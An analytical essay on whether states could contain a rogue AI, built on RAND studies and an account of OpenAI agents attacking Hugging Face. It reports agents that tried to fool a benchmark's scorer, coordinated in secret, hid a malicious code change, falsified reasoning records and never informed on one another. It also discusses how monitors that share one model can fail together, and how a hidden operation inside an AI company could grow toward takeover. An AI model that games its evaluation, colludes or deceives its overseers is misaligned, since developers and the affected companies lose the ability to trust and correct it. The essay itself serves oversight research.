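A government owns its police cars and employs its detectives, but companies own the strongest AI and most of the chips. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that people will need trusted AI systems to oversee untrusted ones, because they will not be able to judge what very capable systems are doing on their own. Any government without its own trusted systems would have to get them from the companies it is meant to supervise.

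Officials ran into this problem in an exercise at RAND. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. About a third of the roughly 50 participants were current or former US government officials, and most of the rest were policy analysts. They played members of the National Security Council advising the president after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and public utilities killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

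Participants noted that most people with the skills to analyze such an AI work for private companies. The government would also need the owners of the affected networks to tell it what the AI was doing. Shutting down robots and vehicles would require help from their manufacturers, many of them foreign.

The first difficulty was finding out who had attacked. Participants wanted to prepare for a military confrontation if China was responsible, but wanted China's help with containment if it was a rogue AI. They could not easily do both, so a wrong guess could have wasted the time in which cooperation might have worked. They found some measures that made sense in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered.

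Many participants thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible, partly because the scenario told them about the AI only after it had spread around the world. Police would also find it nearly impossible to remove a mafia they discovered only after it had members in every town. The more useful finding is that participants knew of no plan for identifying infected systems and shutting them down, and thought the United States had not done the work to make one.

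Outside investigators can depend heavily on the company they are investigating. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two members of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days at the company. OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry, collected the data and could remove confidential information from the published report. It also gave the investigators more than a thousand full records of individual agents' actions, and they found the company very forthcoming.

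Wijk and colleagues spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but wrote that they were conscious of the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. An Italian prosecutor doesn't need an invitation to search a mafioso's office. A government could likewise compel an AI company to open its records, but it would still need the company's engineers to explain them.

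### Reserves for a global emergency

A state's reserves work because soldiers can move to the place where a criminal group is strongest. An AI that had spread to computers in many countries would have no such place. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect.

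The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electronics on the ground. The pulse would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless one with metal siding can cut it to a tenth, so data centres might well survive. But the explosions could wreck the power grids people depend on, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for the start of a war.

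Another option is to shut down the internet, which would make it harder for the AI to spread and for its copies to work together. Vermeer considers three ways to do this.

| Target | Why it might work | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The system that routes traffic between networks | Most traffic would stop if all the largest network companies withdrew their routes at once | Many of the companies are outside the United States, and other networks might find ways around them |
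| The system that turns website names into numerical addresses | Twelve organizations run its 13 main servers, and nine of them are American | Local copies would keep it working for about a day, and an AI may not need it |
| Cables and exchange points | A few large exchanges carry much of the world's traffic | There are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 current or planned undersea cables, besides private links and satellites |

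A shutdown would also disrupt hospitals, payments and the authorities' own communications. It would contain the AI but not remove it, so people would still have to find and delete the copies without using the internet to coordinate.

Vermeer's remaining option is to send software after the rogue AI. Some programs would copy themselves onto the same computers and use up their processing power, while others, which he calls hunter/killer AI, would find the rogue AI and delete it. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they don't yet exist, and people might lose control of them as well. The restrictions that keep a hunter/killer AI under control might also make it too weak to win, which fits Dai's worry that obedient AI would be uncompetitive. That may matter less if the defenders have far more compute, since their AI could run on whole data centres while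 the rogue AI had to steal or rent chips.

All these measures would have to be very thorough. If defenders deleted 95 per cent of a rogue AI's copies and the rest doubled every day, the AI would be back to its original number in a little over four days.

Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to one data centre, although these are the closest equivalent to sending troops to one city. He notes that they would do less damage than a nuclear pulse if the authorities knew which machines to target. His study therefore shows that there is no good last resort once an AI has spread everywhere, but it offers much less evidence about an AI running on a few thousand rented chips. He concludes that governments should agree on a joint response beforehand and focus mainly on preventing such a crisis.

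### What the agents did in the Hugging Face attack

The attack grew out of a security test. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each task is to exploit a particular software flaw. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to leave one another messages.

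Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but expected the program to check how they had got them. Platformer reported that the program made no such check, so the attack was unnecessary.

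They also organized quickly. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), when the agent that set up the board was running out of its computing allowance, it passed its work to a successor with more. This happened without the fighting that often follows when a cartel loses its leader. The successor assigned jobs to other agents, which often passed parts of them on. Some agents took part in experiments that put their own tasks at risk because the results might help the rest.

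No agent informed on the others. According to Platformer, a search of the records found between three and six that briefly considered alerting a human. That is at most about one agent in 200. A plot among 700 people would almost certainly have leaked. States have relied heavily on people who come forward, from Buscetta to shopkeepers who report extortion. The offers that persuade a mafioso to talk, such as a shorter sentence or a new identity, have no obvious value to an AI agent.

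Developers may be able to train agents to report one another instead. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed each other's instructions. If so, different training might change that behaviour, though nobody has shown that it would work reliably in a case like this.

The investigators also had better records than a wiretap could provide. They examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' step-by-step written reasoning. The agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of them. The investigators found no large-scale falsification, but they could not rule out cleverer tampering that might leave no trace. Records like these exist only while the agents run on systems that the developer controls, so investigators would have much less to read if a rogue AI ran on chips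 it had rented itself.

### How serious the attack was

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave her own view separately from the report. Before the inquiry, she had assumed that a few agents had escaped independently. She came to think the attack was more than halfway from the cheating AI systems were known for six months earlier to an AI takeover. She expected that within another six months, agents would be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.

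In Cotra's account, such an operation could interfere with the systems meant to detect it while people kept supplying chips and building better models. Newer models might join it, and the company might give them more of its work, until the operation controlled the company. By then, governments and armies might depend on the same systems. Cotra's six-month forecast covers only the first step, and she presented the rest as plausible, not certain. She also warned that later groups of agents could hide their work better, so there might not be another warning as clear.

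Some readers thought she had overstated the danger. One suggested that the agents were trying very hard to complete their task, and that hiding information or influencing the scorer helped them do it. Another doubted that most of the possible routes to a takeover, including robots, engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, would be open to AI within six months. A third asked why OpenAI had not run the test on machines with no connection to the internet or to each other.

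The evidence supports part of each view. The agents did not set out to gain power, and activity on the board fell sharply after many of their runs ended on 12 July, which suggests that they still depended on OpenAI to keep them running. For the test, OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards that Wijk and colleagues thought would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But OpenAI reports that agents broke into its infrastructure between 13 and 19 July, after the period the investigators examined. METR's May 2026 report on AI companies had already found that agents often broke rules and acted deceptively on hard tasks. A group can also do serious harm without wanting to take over, as most mafias do.

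"Halfway to a takeover" is hard to evaluate because nobody has a way to measure it. Cotra's narrower forecast, about hidden operations inside AI companies, is easier to check. It also matters more for the state's advantage, because AI companies are where a rogue AI would find the most compute.

### When the defenders share a flaw

Wijk and colleagues needed AI to investigate the attack, because the records were far too long for three people to read. They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were running the same model, so it may not have been an impartial investigator. Nearly all the rest used an unreleased OpenAI research model.

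The investigators did not catch the model lying, but could not rule it out. They found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents whose records it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The agent summarizing the records did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked another agent to check, it suggested that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents had approved it.

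Human police officers differ from one another, so a gang usually has to bribe them one at a time. Copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to share weaknesses. If each monitoring system misses a harmful act 10 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, adding monitors soon makes it very unlikely that all of them will miss it. The last column of the table adds a 5 per cent chance that a shared flaw makes all the monitors ignore the act.

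| Number of monitors | Chance that all miss it, with unrelated mistakes | Chance that all miss it, with a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5% |

After two or three monitors, adding more copies of the same model hardly helps, however much compute the defenders have. A different model from another developer would help more, although it might have learned similar habits from similar data. Two different OpenAI models worked together in the Hugging Face attack, and Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also set up unauthorized message boards. People can check a sample of the monitors' work, but the investigators found this difficult because the records were hard to interpret.

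The similarity between copies can also help the defenders. If they have a copy of the rogue AI's model, they can test how it responds to thousands of situations, which no police force could do with a mafia boss. A weakness they find in one copy will probably exist in the others. This helps only if the people or systems running the tests are reliable.

The table sets out how each of the state's advantages would fare against a rogue AI.

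| State's advantage over criminals | Counterpart against rogue AI | Does it hold? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority over people and businesses | Control over chip makers, data centres, cloud companies and banks | Largely, within a country's borders and when the authorities know where to look | O'Keefe and colleagues on chips; EU powers since August 2026, which no rogue AI has yet tested |
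| Lawful procedure, which wins cooperation | AI agents that refuse illegal orders | Probably, if legislators approve fast procedures in advance | Argument rather than experience |
| Wiretaps and bank records | Records of what AI agents do and write | Yes on a developer's own systems, much less elsewhere | 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined |
| Informers | AI agents that report other agents | Not in the one large case so far | Platformer on the Hugging Face attack |
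| Its own police and experts | Companies' models, chips and staff | Only with the companies' help | The exercise that Smith and colleagues ran |
| Reserves | Local shutdowns, or measures with worldwide effect | Perhaps locally; no reliable option against an AI that has spread everywhere | Vermeer, who studied only the worldwide measures |
| Officers who are mostly loyal | Defending AI systems without hidden flaws | Doubtful if they all run the same model | Wijk and colleagues, who could not rule out that their own AI had misled them |
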